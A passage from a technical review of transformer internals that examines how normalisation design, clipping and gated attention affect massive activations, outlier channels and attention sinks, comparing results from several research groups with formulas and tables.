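PreAffine performed worse than the baseline at 4 bits, despite halving the peak of the residual stream. A likely reason is that low-bit matrix multiplication uses the vector after normalisation, where PreAffine leaves a larger outlier. In the worked example, a gain of 0.004 leaves the outlier at 0.20, smaller than its neighbours at 0.62, while PreAffine's gain of 0.06 would leave it at 3.0.

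### Why training might need rescaling

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why effective training needs rescaling. Their experiments show that models use rescaling when they can and perform slightly better with a gate, but they do not show what goes wrong when inputs to a block are too strong.

One candidate explanation involves gradients, which determine how each parameter changes during training. RMSNorm divides gradients by the same denominator as activations. In the worked example, an outlier of 80 shrinks the gradient passing back through the ordinary channels to about 62% of its former size. Chen and Yao (2026) argue in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* that massive activations arise partly in response to gradients from many later tokens concentrating on the attention sink. A large activation there weakens those gradients.

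McClendon and colleagues tested the relationship by removing large channels one at a time at the sink token. The gradient changed in inverse proportion to the token's root-mean-square size, whichever channel they removed. Removing the largest channel changed that size by only about 5%, so the attenuation in this small model comes from many channels together.

They also enlarged either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, matching the two changes for their effect on the token's overall size. Further training removed 73% of the excess in the first case and 71% in the second, so it seemed to regulate overall size, which the rescaling formula also depends on, more than any particular channel.

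The gradient explanation may not apply to persistent channels, because these are also large at ordinary tokens, which collect less gradient from later tokens than a sink does. The gate experiments also do not show whether training needs weaker activations or weaker gradients, because a sigmoid gate reduces both.

More recent evidence suggests that GatedNorm makes training more stable. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, built it into Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 125-billion-parameter model. The model carries four parallel residual streams, normalises each and applies a separate gate to every channel before averaging the streams. In a stress test at four times the best learning rate, the previous architecture had frequent loss spikes while the new one remained stable. The two designs differ in several ways, but a further pair of runs that differed only in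 the gate showed that it was a key contributor to the stability. In an ordinary 28-layer pre-norm model, adding GatedNorm lowered the loss by only 0.002, which suggests that its main benefit there may be stability.

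## Training without standard normalisation, or with more of it

If large channels act through normalisation, changing the normalisation should change the outliers. Several groups have tested this by training models on the same text with different normalisation. These comparisons give the strongest evidence for an architectural cause, because differences in training data cannot explain the results.

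Researchers first suspected that LayerNorm's learned gains and biases caused the outliers. In 2024, He and colleagues compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned parameters in models of about 130 million parameters, trained on roughly 330 million tokens of code at a peak learning rate of 0.001. Outliers appeared with all three, and the version without learned parameters had the highest kurtosis. Learned gains are therefore not necessary for outliers, but the normalisation itself could still be a cause.

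### The Outlier Protected block

Simply deleting the normalisation layers would not be a fair test, because transformers without them usually learn more slowly or become unstable. He and colleagues designed a replacement, the Outlier Protected block, which provides two benefits of normalisation by other means:

$$\hat h = h + \beta\,\mathrm{Attn}(h),\qquad h' = \hat h + \beta\,\mathrm{FF}(c\,\hat h)$$

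The factor $\beta$ limits how much each block changes the residual stream. In a pre-norm model, the stream grows as blocks add to it, but normalised inputs keep each block's output at a similar size, so later blocks change the stream proportionally less. A $\beta$ below 1 has much the same effect. He and colleagues started $\beta$ at 0.1 in models with 1.2 billion parameters and at 0.05 in their largest model. The optional constant $c$ keeps the inputs to the feed-forward nonlinearity close to 1 in size.

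The other benefit concerns attention. Without normalisation, queries and keys can grow until softmax gives nearly all the weight to a single token, a failure called entropy collapse. The Outlier Protected block usually prevents this with query-key normalisation, which normalises each query $q$ and key $k$ before comparing them:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(q)\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

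With gains of 1, both normalised vectors have length $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so the score cannot exceed $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, or about 11.3 for a head with 128 entries. The block still contains some normalisation, but none of it acts on the residual stream.

Limiting the attention scores was essential. At 320 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens, the full block reached a perplexity of 16.2. Without query-key normalisation, it reached 16.6, but only when the software guarded against very large scores; otherwise, training failed. A lower learning rate made training stable but left perplexity at 17.4.

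The complete block matched pre-norm models at every size:

| Parameters | Tokens | Peak learning rate | Kurtosis, pre-norm | Kurtosis, Outlier Protected | Result, pre-norm and Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.3 billion | 0.001 | – | – | perplexity 19.1 and 18.9 |
| 320 million | 3.3 billion | 0.001 | – | – | perplexity 16.2 and 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 4.2 billion | 0.001 | over 1,000 in the worst layer | at most about 20 | perplexity 13.9 and 13.9 |
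| 1.2 billion | 90 billion | 0.001 | at least 10 times higher | – | closely matching loss |
| 7 billion | 6 billion | 0.0003 | over 600, averaged over layers | peak below 10 | matching loss |

The first three rows use a collection of books and the last two use educational web text. Kurtosis exaggerates the improvement because it depends on the fourth power of channel size. The 7-billion-parameter model has 4,096 channels. If a single channel were responsible, it would be about 50 times as large as the rest at a kurtosis of 600, and about 14 times as large at a kurtosis of 10. He et al. also describe differences in kurtosis of up to four orders of magnitude at 1.2 billion parameters. This is impossible under their definition, because kurtosis in a model with 2,048 channels can only range from 1 to 2,048.

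The Outlier Protected design still greatly reduces the loss in performance from quantisation. He et al. trained OPT models with 125 million parameters on about 12 billion tokens, at a learning rate of 0.0004, and then stored their weights and activations in eight bits. This raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4 in the pre-norm model, but only from 15.64 to 16.01 in the Outlier Protected model.

The Outlier Protected models lack even the usual normalisation before the output matrix. When He and colleagues restored only that layer in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before it and hardly changed in the earlier ones. This smaller change links the outliers more directly to normalisation, but because the kurtosis measure averages over tokens, the experiments do not show whether normalisation affected persistent channels, massive activations or both.

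### Outliers and the similarity of tokens

He and colleagues looked for an explanation in signal propagation, the study of how the similarity between tokens' hidden vectors changes from layer to layer. Let $X$ hold the vectors of $n$ tokens, one per row, with $d$ channels and a mean squared entry of 1. The squared entries of $X^\top X$, which compares channels, have the same sum as those of $XX^\top$, which compares tokens. Separating out the diagonal of $X^\top X$ gives

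$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}(XX^\top)_{ab}^2$$

If all the token vectors have the same length, it follows that

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(X)\le d\cdot\overline{\cos^2}$$

where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens, including each token with itself. High kurtosis is therefore possible only when tokens look alike. With 2,048 channels, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires a root-mean-square similarity of at least 0.70. In the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model, the layer whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000 was also the one with the most similar tokens, with an average similarity that peaked above 0.8.

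The inequality does not show that similarity causes outliers. If every token had the same vector and all its entries were 1 or −1, similarity would be at its maximum and kurtosis at its minimum. Outliers could also cause similarity, since a channel with a large value of the same sign at every token makes all the vectors point in a similar direction.

He et al. added a small factor $\beta$ to the pre-norm model while keeping its normalisation. Tokens became less similar and peak kurtosis fell about tenfold, while perplexity rose by 0.2. This supports a link between token similarity and peak kurtosis, although $\beta$ may affect each separately. The link also does not hold under some optimisers.

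### Normalising the output of each block

Adding normalisation can reduce outliers as well. A pre-norm model normalises what each block reads but not what it writes. Sandwich normalisation does both:

$$h_{i+1}=h_i+\mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big)$$

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues compared this layout with three others, using the same 7-billion-parameter set-up as in their feed-forward tests: 100 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.0003. (Their settings table lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, which makes only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong. The models share the same recipe either way.)

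| Normalisation | Largest activation | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3,818 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Sandwich | 520 | 9.8 | 44.7% |
| Output of each block, plus queries and keys | 92 | 10.0 | 42.0% |
| Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 10.0 | 61.0% |

All three alternatives reduced the largest activation at least sevenfold, without raising perplexity or removing attention sinks. The new peaks are also well below any that Sun and colleagues got by changing only the training settings. Only the peak of 92 is below the usual cut-off of 100 for massive activations. Sun and colleagues report no medians for these runs, so it is unclear whether the other two peaks pass the relative test.

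Sandwich normalisation reduces outlier values partly because it limits what each block can add to a channel to $\sqrt d$ when gains are 1. With 4,096 channels, that limit is 64, so a value of 520 would need at least nine blocks. In the pre-norm model, a single step-up block can write a value of several thousand.

However, normalising block outputs limits outliers only while the learned gains stay moderate, because the ceiling on those outputs rises with the gains, and training can enlarge them. Gemma-3 also normalises block outputs, and according to Owen and colleagues, an investigation traced its extreme activations to the output normalisation itself.

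Limiting the absolute size of activations does not guarantee balanced channels either, because a few channels can still dominate when all the values are small. The older post-norm layout normalises the residual stream itself after each block. In He and colleagues' 130-million-parameter experiments, the post-norm model had smaller overall activations than the Outlier Protected model in every block except the first, but its kurtosis was much higher.

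In the design that peaked at 92, Sun and colleagues kept the output normalisation but replaced the usual input normalisation with query-key normalisation. They conclude that massive activations arise mainly to influence queries and keys. But the value projections and feed-forward blocks also lost their normalised inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the role of queries and keys. A large channel could no longer shrink the others in those inputs, which might also explain why the outliers almost disappeared.

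Results from other models suggest that query-key normalisation weakens outlier channels but does not eliminate them. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that, in a model with 290 million parameters, it lowered the prominence of the largest fixed channel from 28.3 to 6.8 and made that channel's values much less concentrated on the start token. The paper's main proposal was to split the residual stream into two parts, one of them protected and used to produce the model's answer. The outlier reappeared in the protected part, in the same channel as in the other part. At a much larger scale, Qwen3 combines query-key normalisation with ordinary pre-norm and still has massive activations above 1,000.

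### Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh removes the interaction between channels. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced it as a substitute for normalisation layers:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_j=g_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+b_j$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number that all channels share, while $g_j$ and $b_j$ are a learned gain and bias for each channel. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. With $\alpha$ at its default starting value of 0.5, an input of 10 becomes 0.9999 and an input of 1,000 becomes 1. If a channel's value grows beyond 10, the growth therefore has almost no effect on the next block and doesn't change the other channels, whereas under RMSNorm a growing channel shrinks all the others.

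Three groups have trained language models with Dynamic Tanh and measured the outliers:

| | Sun and colleagues | Owen and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Layers and channels | 32 and 4,096 | 16 and 2,048 | 28 and 2,048 |
| Learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0043 |
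| Learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 |
| Peak activation, RMSNorm | 3,818 | 1,416 | 6,000 |
| Peak activation, Dynamic Tanh | 153 | 47 | 73 |
| Performance, RMSNorm | perplexity 10.1 | 50.3% mean accuracy | loss 1.964 |
| Performance, Dynamic Tanh | perplexity 10.0 | 49.9% mean accuracy | loss 2.216 |

The groups agree that Dynamic Tanh reduces outliers, lowering the peak activation by a factor of 25 to 82. A change in overall scale does not explain the drop, because the ratio of the peak to the median also fell in Owen and colleagues' model, from about 1,770 to 26.

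Studies disagree about how much training without standard normalisation hurts performance. Sun and colleagues found no drop, and Owen and colleagues measured an average drop of 0.4 points over seven tasks. Qiu and colleagues found that loss rose by 0.252, or about 29% more perplexity. Their paper gives the gap as 0.259, but that figure matches their baseline with gated attention, not the ordinary one. They conclude that normalisation, together with outliers, is essential for stable training and good performance.

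### Why the results on Dynamic Tanh conflict

Model size alone cannot explain the conflict, because the drop in performance occurred at the middle of the three sizes. The numbers of training tokens are also similar, but the learning rates differ much more. All three Dynamic Tanh models were trained at rates between 0.0003 and 0.0006, while Qiu and colleagues' normalised baseline was trained at 0.0043, more than eight times the rate of their Dynamic Tanh model.

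They chose this low rate after trying four, from 0.0005 to 0.004, and finding that plain Dynamic Tanh converged only at the lowest. They therefore compare the designs with each at the best rate it can tolerate, whereas Sun and colleagues compare them at one moderate rate. Both results can be true if Dynamic Tanh works well at low learning rates but prevents a model from benefiting from high ones.

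A low learning rate can raise loss even with normalisation. When Sun and colleagues cut the rate of their pre-norm model from 0.0003 to 0.000075, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, an increase of about 0.16 in loss. A low learning rate could also explain much of Qiu and colleagues' gap of 0.252, but how much is unknown because they report no normalised model at 0.0005.

*Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) independently supports this explanation. In 1-billion-parameter Llama models with Dynamic Tanh, higher learning rates made activation variance grow sharply, which made training harder. The paper proposes a competing tanh-based layer, which trained stably over a wide range of learning rates.

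Implementation details may also matter. In models for tasks other than language, *Transformers without Normalization* found that tuning the learning rate or the initial value of $\alpha$ improved results only slightly. Owen and colleagues had to set up their language model more carefully. They started $\alpha$ at 1.0 in the attention modules and 0.5 before the output matrix, and multiplied the embeddings by a learned factor that started at $\sqrt d$ to ensure convergence. They also drew the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, compared with 0.006 in the baseline, because other values gave drastically worse results.

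Neither Sun and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues give their starting value of $\alpha$ or say whether they scaled the embeddings. Two of Sun's co-authors, Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun, helped to invent Dynamic Tanh, so the group may have known how to configure it for language models. Poor settings could have lowered the highest learning rate at which Qiu and colleagues' models trained stably, so the two explanations are compatible.

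The models also differ in attention design. Qiu and colleagues used eight query heads of 256 entries each, while Sun and colleagues used 32 heads of 128. There is good reason to suspect attention, because Qiu and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance by changing it. With a gate on the attention output, the Dynamic Tanh model trained stably even at the baseline's learning rate. It did best at a rate of 0.002, where its loss of 2.041 was 0.084 higher than that of the gated RMSNorm model.

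In experiments by He and colleagues, unnormalised models also needed a lower learning rate and lost performance until query-key normalisation controlled the attention scores. In both studies, much of the performance loss from removing normalisation was due to unstable attention, and changing attention alone recovered much of it.

Owen and colleagues' small loss in accuracy also depends on the baseline. They matched the baseline's 50.3% by combining Dynamic Tanh with a method that rescales weights during training to keep their variance at a target. The same method raised the RMSNorm model's accuracy to 52.5%, so when both models used it, the one with Dynamic Tanh was 2.2 points less accurate at the same learning rate.

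### Clipping activations during training

Qiu and colleagues also suppressed outliers without changing the normalisation. They capped every value in the residual stream at a fixed magnitude throughout training, in the same 2-billion-parameter models and at the full learning rate of 0.0043:

| Attention | Cap on magnitude | Final loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | none (peak 6,000) | 1.964 | – |
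| | 1,000 | 1.970 | +0.006 |
| | 100 | diverged | – |
| | 10 | diverged | – |
| Gated softmax | none (peak 2,800) | 1.957 | – |
| | 1,000 | 1.958 | +0.001 |
| | 10 | 1.960 | +0.003 |

With ordinary attention, a cap of 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes, and caps of 100 or less made training diverge early. With the gate, the model could train with a cap of 10, which is 1/280 of its usual peak, and perplexity rose by about 0.3%.

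Two models trained successfully without values above 100, so the divergence does not prove that transformers need them. Sun and colleagues' model with normalised queries and keys peaked at 92, and Owen and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh model peaked at 47. A cap differs from these designs because the architecture still produces large values, which the cap then blocks. Once a value reaches the cap, small changes to it don't affect later layers, so no gradient passes back through it and training has no direct signal to make the responsible block write a smaller value. The instability could come from the missing gradient, from the missing outliers or from both.

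Qiu and colleagues interpret the small losses in the gated models as evidence that persistent channels also contribute to performance. This is plausible because gating removes most of the massive activations. But differences of 0.001 and 0.003 between single training runs are weak evidence, since different random seeds alone might produce gaps that large.

### Whether good training needs large values

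The clipping results and the failures of plain Dynamic Tanh are the main evidence that large values are necessary. The Outlier Protected block is evidence that at least the most extreme outliers are not, because it matched pre-norm training for 90 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001. Sandwich normalisation even improved perplexity slightly while reducing the peak value to 520.

McClendon and colleagues cite another counterexample, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained on a trillion tokens. Park and colleagues avoided the usual outliers by replacing the Adam optimiser, so normalisation is not the only factor that affects whether outliers develop.

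Qiu and colleagues also trained a model with gates on both the attention output and the Dynamic Tanh layers. It reached a loss of 1.969 with a peak activation of only 53, while the ordinary pre-norm model reached 1.964 with a peak of 6,000. Their best comparable model, with gates and RMSNorm, reached 1.951, so normalisation may still have some advantage. But the first two results show that a model can perform about as well as a standard transformer without large values if it can rescale its inputs in another way, as the rescaling hypothesis predicts.

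Researchers still dispute whether a model needs such a replacement. Sun and colleagues' Dynamic Tanh model matched the baseline without an explicit gate, but they tested it at only one learning rate. Training both designs over the same range of learning rates, with the same settings for $\alpha$ and the embeddings, would show how much of any drop in performance comes from losing normalisation and how much from training too slowly.

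The effect of normalisation on outliers is much better established. All four groups found that changing the normalisation while keeping the data fixed lowered peak activation or kurtosis, in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Pre-norm lets the residual stream grow without limit and lets large values affect every other channel. The normalisation design therefore largely determines whether extreme values can develop, though it is unclear how much a model loses without them.

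## How outliers shape attention maps, and what happens when attention is changed

Sandwich normalisation greatly reduces the largest activations but barely changes the sink ratio, so attention sinks do not depend on extreme activations. In ordinary pre-norm models, though, sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens, and the attention formula shows how one can lead to the other.

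### From a massive activation to an attention sink

Normalisation makes the tokens with massive activations nearly identical. In LLaMA2-7B, one token has massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547, and another has 802 and 477. The remaining channels add almost nothing to either token's root-mean-square size, so both pairs become roughly 55 and 33 before the learned gains are applied. Ordinary values of 0.2 shrink to less than 0.02, leaving each vector with two large entries and thousands of tiny ones. Sun and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in LLaMA2-7B, where the cosine similarity between tokens with massive activations varies before the step-up block and approaches 1 after it.

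Each head then multiplies the normalised vector $\tilde h$ by its key matrix $W_K$. If $w_c$ is the column of $W_K$ that reads channel $c$, the key of such a token is approximately

$$k_s\approx \tilde h_{1415}\,w_{1415}+\tilde h_{2533}\,w_{2533}$$

The two coefficients barely change from text to text, so the key barely changes. Sun and colleagues found that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B.

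An and colleagues give an example from the third layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the query and key vectors at tokens with massive activations align in entries 58 and 122. This alignment greatly increases their dot product. The common Hugging Face version of LLaMA applies rotary position encoding to entries $i$ and $i+64$ as a pair. If An and colleagues used that version, entries 58 and 122 form one of its slowest-rotating pairs, which turns by only about 28 degrees over 2,048 tokens. Distant tokens could then attend to the sink almost as easily as nearby ones.

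A sink also requires queries from other tokens to match its key. Sun and colleagues report that queries in some heads lie closer to the fixed sink key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, while in other heads they are about equally close to both. They show one head of each type in a two-dimensional projection, which can distort distances, so the geometry is plausible but not well measured.

The match does not have to be extreme. Suppose that the sink's attention score, before softmax, exceeds the scores of the other $n-1$ tokens by $M$, and that those other scores are all equal. The sink's share of attention is then

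$$A_s=\frac{e^M}{e^M+n-1}$$

In a text of 2,048 tokens, a gap of 7.6 gives the sink half of the attention, and a gap of 10.6 gives it 95%. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that in LLaMA2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. This pattern begins in layer 3, right after the massive activations appear.

The sink receives a large share of attention but adds little content to the output because its value vector is small. An and colleagues observed this in most heads and layers. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that the value-matrix columns for massive channels are weakened, which would make the sink's value vector small.

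The gating-channel test by Mao and colleagues supports this causal path. Changing the channel's value lowered the first token's average share of attention from 0.89 to 0.46 over ten natural sentences, and the massive activations disappeared when the channel was set to −25.

Part of the remaining 0.46 would be there even without a sink, because the measure includes the first token's attention to itself, which is always 1, and early tokens have few other tokens to attend to. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first token would still score 0.29 in a ten-token sentence. The intervention may therefore have removed most of the sink, depending on sentence length.

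### Larger heads make stronger sinks

If a sink depends on separating its key from ordinary keys, smaller heads should form weaker sinks because they have fewer dimensions in which to separate them. Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style models by varying the number of dimensions per head, both with the number of heads fixed at 32 and with the total width fixed at 4,096.

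| Entries per head | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Peak activation, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed width | Peak activation, fixed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 291 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 315 | 30.8% | 1,750 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 829 | 41.1% | 1,916 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 2,112 | 44.1% | 2,523 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 3,429 |

The sink ratio here is the share of heads in which at least one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of attention on average. It rises with head size in both series, as the geometric explanation predicts.

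Sun and colleagues conclude that head size matters most and that adding heads makes only a marginal difference. This holds for large heads, where going from 8 to 32 heads raised the sink ratio only from 37.1% to 46.0%. With 16 entries per head, however, the model with 256 heads has three times the sink ratio of the model with 32, so total attention width also matters when heads are small. Models with small heads also predicted text less well, with a perplexity of 11.3 for 32 heads of 8 entries against 10.1 for the standard design, so poorer training could explain part of the difference.

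### What a sink does to a head's output

A sink with a small value vector might seem to have no effect, but it changes how much a head adds to the residual stream. Let $p_i$ be the share of attention that token $i$ gives to the sink, $v_s$ the sink's value vector, and $\bar v_i$ the weighted average of the other values, with weights rescaled to sum to 1. The head's output is exactly

$$o_i=p_i\,v_s+(1-p_i)\,\bar v_i$$

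Researchers have proposed three functions for sinks, which correspond to different parts of this formula.

Sun and colleagues (2024) emphasise the first term. They argue that massive activations act as fixed biases, constants that a model adds to its calculations whatever the input. To test this, they changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear:

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
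|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Perplexity is measured on WikiText, and accuracy is averaged over five multiple-choice tasks. As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of ordinary activations, which did not hurt performance. They also split LLaMA2-7B's attention output for the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." into the contribution from the sink tokens and the contribution from all other tokens. The sink tokens contributed almost the same vector at every position.

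The test in the table shows that the massive activations are constant, but it does not show that their effect is constant. Replacing these activations with their mean keeps the sink's key and value almost the same, but the sink's share of attention can still differ between queries, so the factor $1-p_i$ can vary from token to token.

An and colleagues argue that the purpose of the outliers is to provide a "context-aware scaling factor" for a head's update. A token whose meaning is already clear may need little information from its context, and a sink lets the head make a small update there and a large one elsewhere. They measured between 20% and 95% of attention at outlier tokens, which would leave between 80% and 5% of the ordinary contribution.

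Sun and colleagues (2026) describe sinks as an implicit gate, which can almost close a head that has nothing useful to add. The mathematics supports the comparison. If $z_s$ is the score for the sink and $Z_i$ is the sum of the exponentials of the other scores, then

$$1-p_i=\frac{Z_i}{Z_i+e^{z_s}}=\sigma(\ln Z_i-z_s)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, the usual choice for a gate in a neural network. The gate opens when some other token matches the query well, since this raises $Z_i$, and closes when none does. The gate and the scaling factor are mathematically the same. What distinguishes Sun and colleagues' version is a claim about its use, that it lets certain heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant context.

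### Five versions of attention in GPT-2

If outliers serve as either a fixed bias or a scaling factor, supplying the right one directly should make them unnecessary. An and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models to test which replacement works. In the last three columns of the table, $y_i$ is the ordinary attention output for token $i$, and $p_i$ is the share of attention that goes to an extra learned key $k'$, with value $v'$.

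| Variant | Formula | Output for token $i$ | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\big)V$ | $y_i$ | yes |
| Fixed bias | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\big)V+v'$ | $y_i+v'$ | yes |
| Context-aware bias | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\big)V+\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{Q[K^\top\,k']}{\sqrt d}\big)\begin{bmatrix}0\\v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$ | $y_i+p_i\,v'$ | yes |
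| Attention bias | $\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{Q[K^\top\,k']}{\sqrt d}\big)\begin{bmatrix}V\\v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$ | $(1-p_i)\,y_i+p_i\,v'$ | no |
| Context-aware scaling | $S_c(x)\cdot\mathrm{softmax}\big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\big)V$ | $S_c(x_i)\,y_i$ | no |

Each model has about 124 million parameters and was trained for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens, using the open-source NanoGPT code. The context-aware bias and the attention bias both add $p_i\,v'$, but only the attention bias also multiplies the ordinary output by $1-p_i$. Outliers disappeared only with that multiplication, so adding a bias alone was not enough to remove them.

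This result also changes the interpretation of an experiment by Sun and colleagues (2024), who trained a GPT-2 model with the same learned key and value and found no massive activations. They took this as support for the fixed-bias account. However, the learned key supplies a scaling factor as well as a bias, and An and colleagues' comparison suggests that the scaling factor explains their absence. In the same experiment, placing an extra sink token before the text did not prevent massive activations, probably because this token still passes through the residual stream and needs large values there to get a distinctive key, whereas the learned key enters each head directly.

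An and colleagues judged the outcome from plots of the largest activations in small models, so subtler differences could have escaped them. Two further checks gave the same result. A 120-million-parameter TinyLLaMA model with the explicit scaling factor developed no systematic outliers, so the effect does not depend on GPT-2's design. Nor did a GPT-2 model with sigmoid attention, which replaces softmax with

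$$\mathrm{SigmoidAttn}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}+b\right)V$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so a head can give every token a weight near zero and does not need a sink.

### Effects on compression

The model with explicit scaling was also much easier to compress. An and colleagues stored the weights in eight bits or removed the smallest half of them, then measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

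| Model | Original | 8-bit weights | Half the weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-2 | 27.24 | 93.44 | 7,235.68 |
| With context-aware scaling | 26.95 | 29.22 | 39.47 |

The scaling factor adds only about 0.1 million parameters. It made training faster at first, though the final validation losses were similar.

A single outlier weight makes eight-bit rounding coarser for all the weights that share its scale, which can explain the first comparison. The second comparison is more surprising, because removing the smallest weights leaves the outliers intact. An and colleagues report that the default model failed but don't trace the failure to particular weights, so it is less clear how outliers would have caused it.

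### Gates on the attention output

Alibaba researchers tested explicit gates on a much larger scale. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. Their preferred design multiplies the output $Y$ of the attention heads by a gate that depends on the current token:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

$X$ is the normalised hidden vector and $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix. They apply the gate before the final attention matrix combines the heads. The models below have 15 billion parameters, use 2.54 billion of them for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens. Peak activation is the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

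| Gate | Average gate value | Peak activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| one per output channel | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| one per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| per channel, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| on the value vectors | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| per channel, independent of input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
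| per channel, limited to 0.5–1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The last row tests the gating account directly. A gate that cannot fall below 0.5, and so can never shut off a head, left the attention sink almost intact. The gates with the lowest average values, often close to zero, nearly eliminated the sink.

A gate on the value vectors lowered the peak by 88%, but the first token still drew 29.7% of attention. Such a gate depends on the token that supplies the information, not the token that receives it. It can shrink the sink's value vector without massive activations, but it cannot turn a head off for one query and on for another. A sink would still be useful for that, which would explain why it remained.

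Lower perplexity alone does not show that sinks are harmful, because a gate also increases what a head can compute. The value and output matrices in an ordinary head act as one linear map, and a gate between them adds a non-linear step. Normalising each head's output, without any gate, lowered perplexity to 5.847. Extra parameters explain less of the gain, because using the same number for additional query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953.

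Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in their 7-billion-parameter models, varying what the gate depends on:

| Gate depends on | Number of gates | Peak activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | – | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| current hidden vector | one per channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| current hidden vector | one per head | 186 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| current hidden vector | one per token | 316 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
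| nothing (a learned constant) | one per channel | 1,922 | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| position | not given | 1,755 | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| token embedding | not given | 1,966 | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Both groups found that a gate must respond to the current hidden vector and act separately on each head to remove most of the sinks. They also tested a constant scaling factor, which An and colleagues did not. A constant factor doesn't remove sinks, so the scaling must depend on context. The single gate per token cut the peak activation by 92% but left two-thirds of the sink ratio, which is more evidence that massive activations and sinks don't always occur together.

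Results from smaller models are less consistent. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that a gate in Pythia-410M reduced massive activations and lowered the paper's measure of attention concentration from 0.084 to 0.013. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tried two other gate designs in 124-million-parameter models and found a sink at the first position with both. The Pythia-410M result suggests that small size alone does not explain these sinks. Gate design is a more likely explanation, given how much it mattered in the larger models.

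A small pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) also separated the two effects. A gate cut the average largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2, without a matching fall in attention to the sink. In another pair of models, the researchers replaced the running sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier block outputs. The largest activation fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention to the sink rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest input, so part of the drop in activation follows from the design.

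### Stability and long texts

Gating also allowed higher learning rates. Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained 48-layer models with 1.7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. At a learning rate of 0.008, the ordinary design diverged, while the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078, slightly better than the 7.101 it reached at 0.0053. The researchers suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in 16-bit arithmetic.

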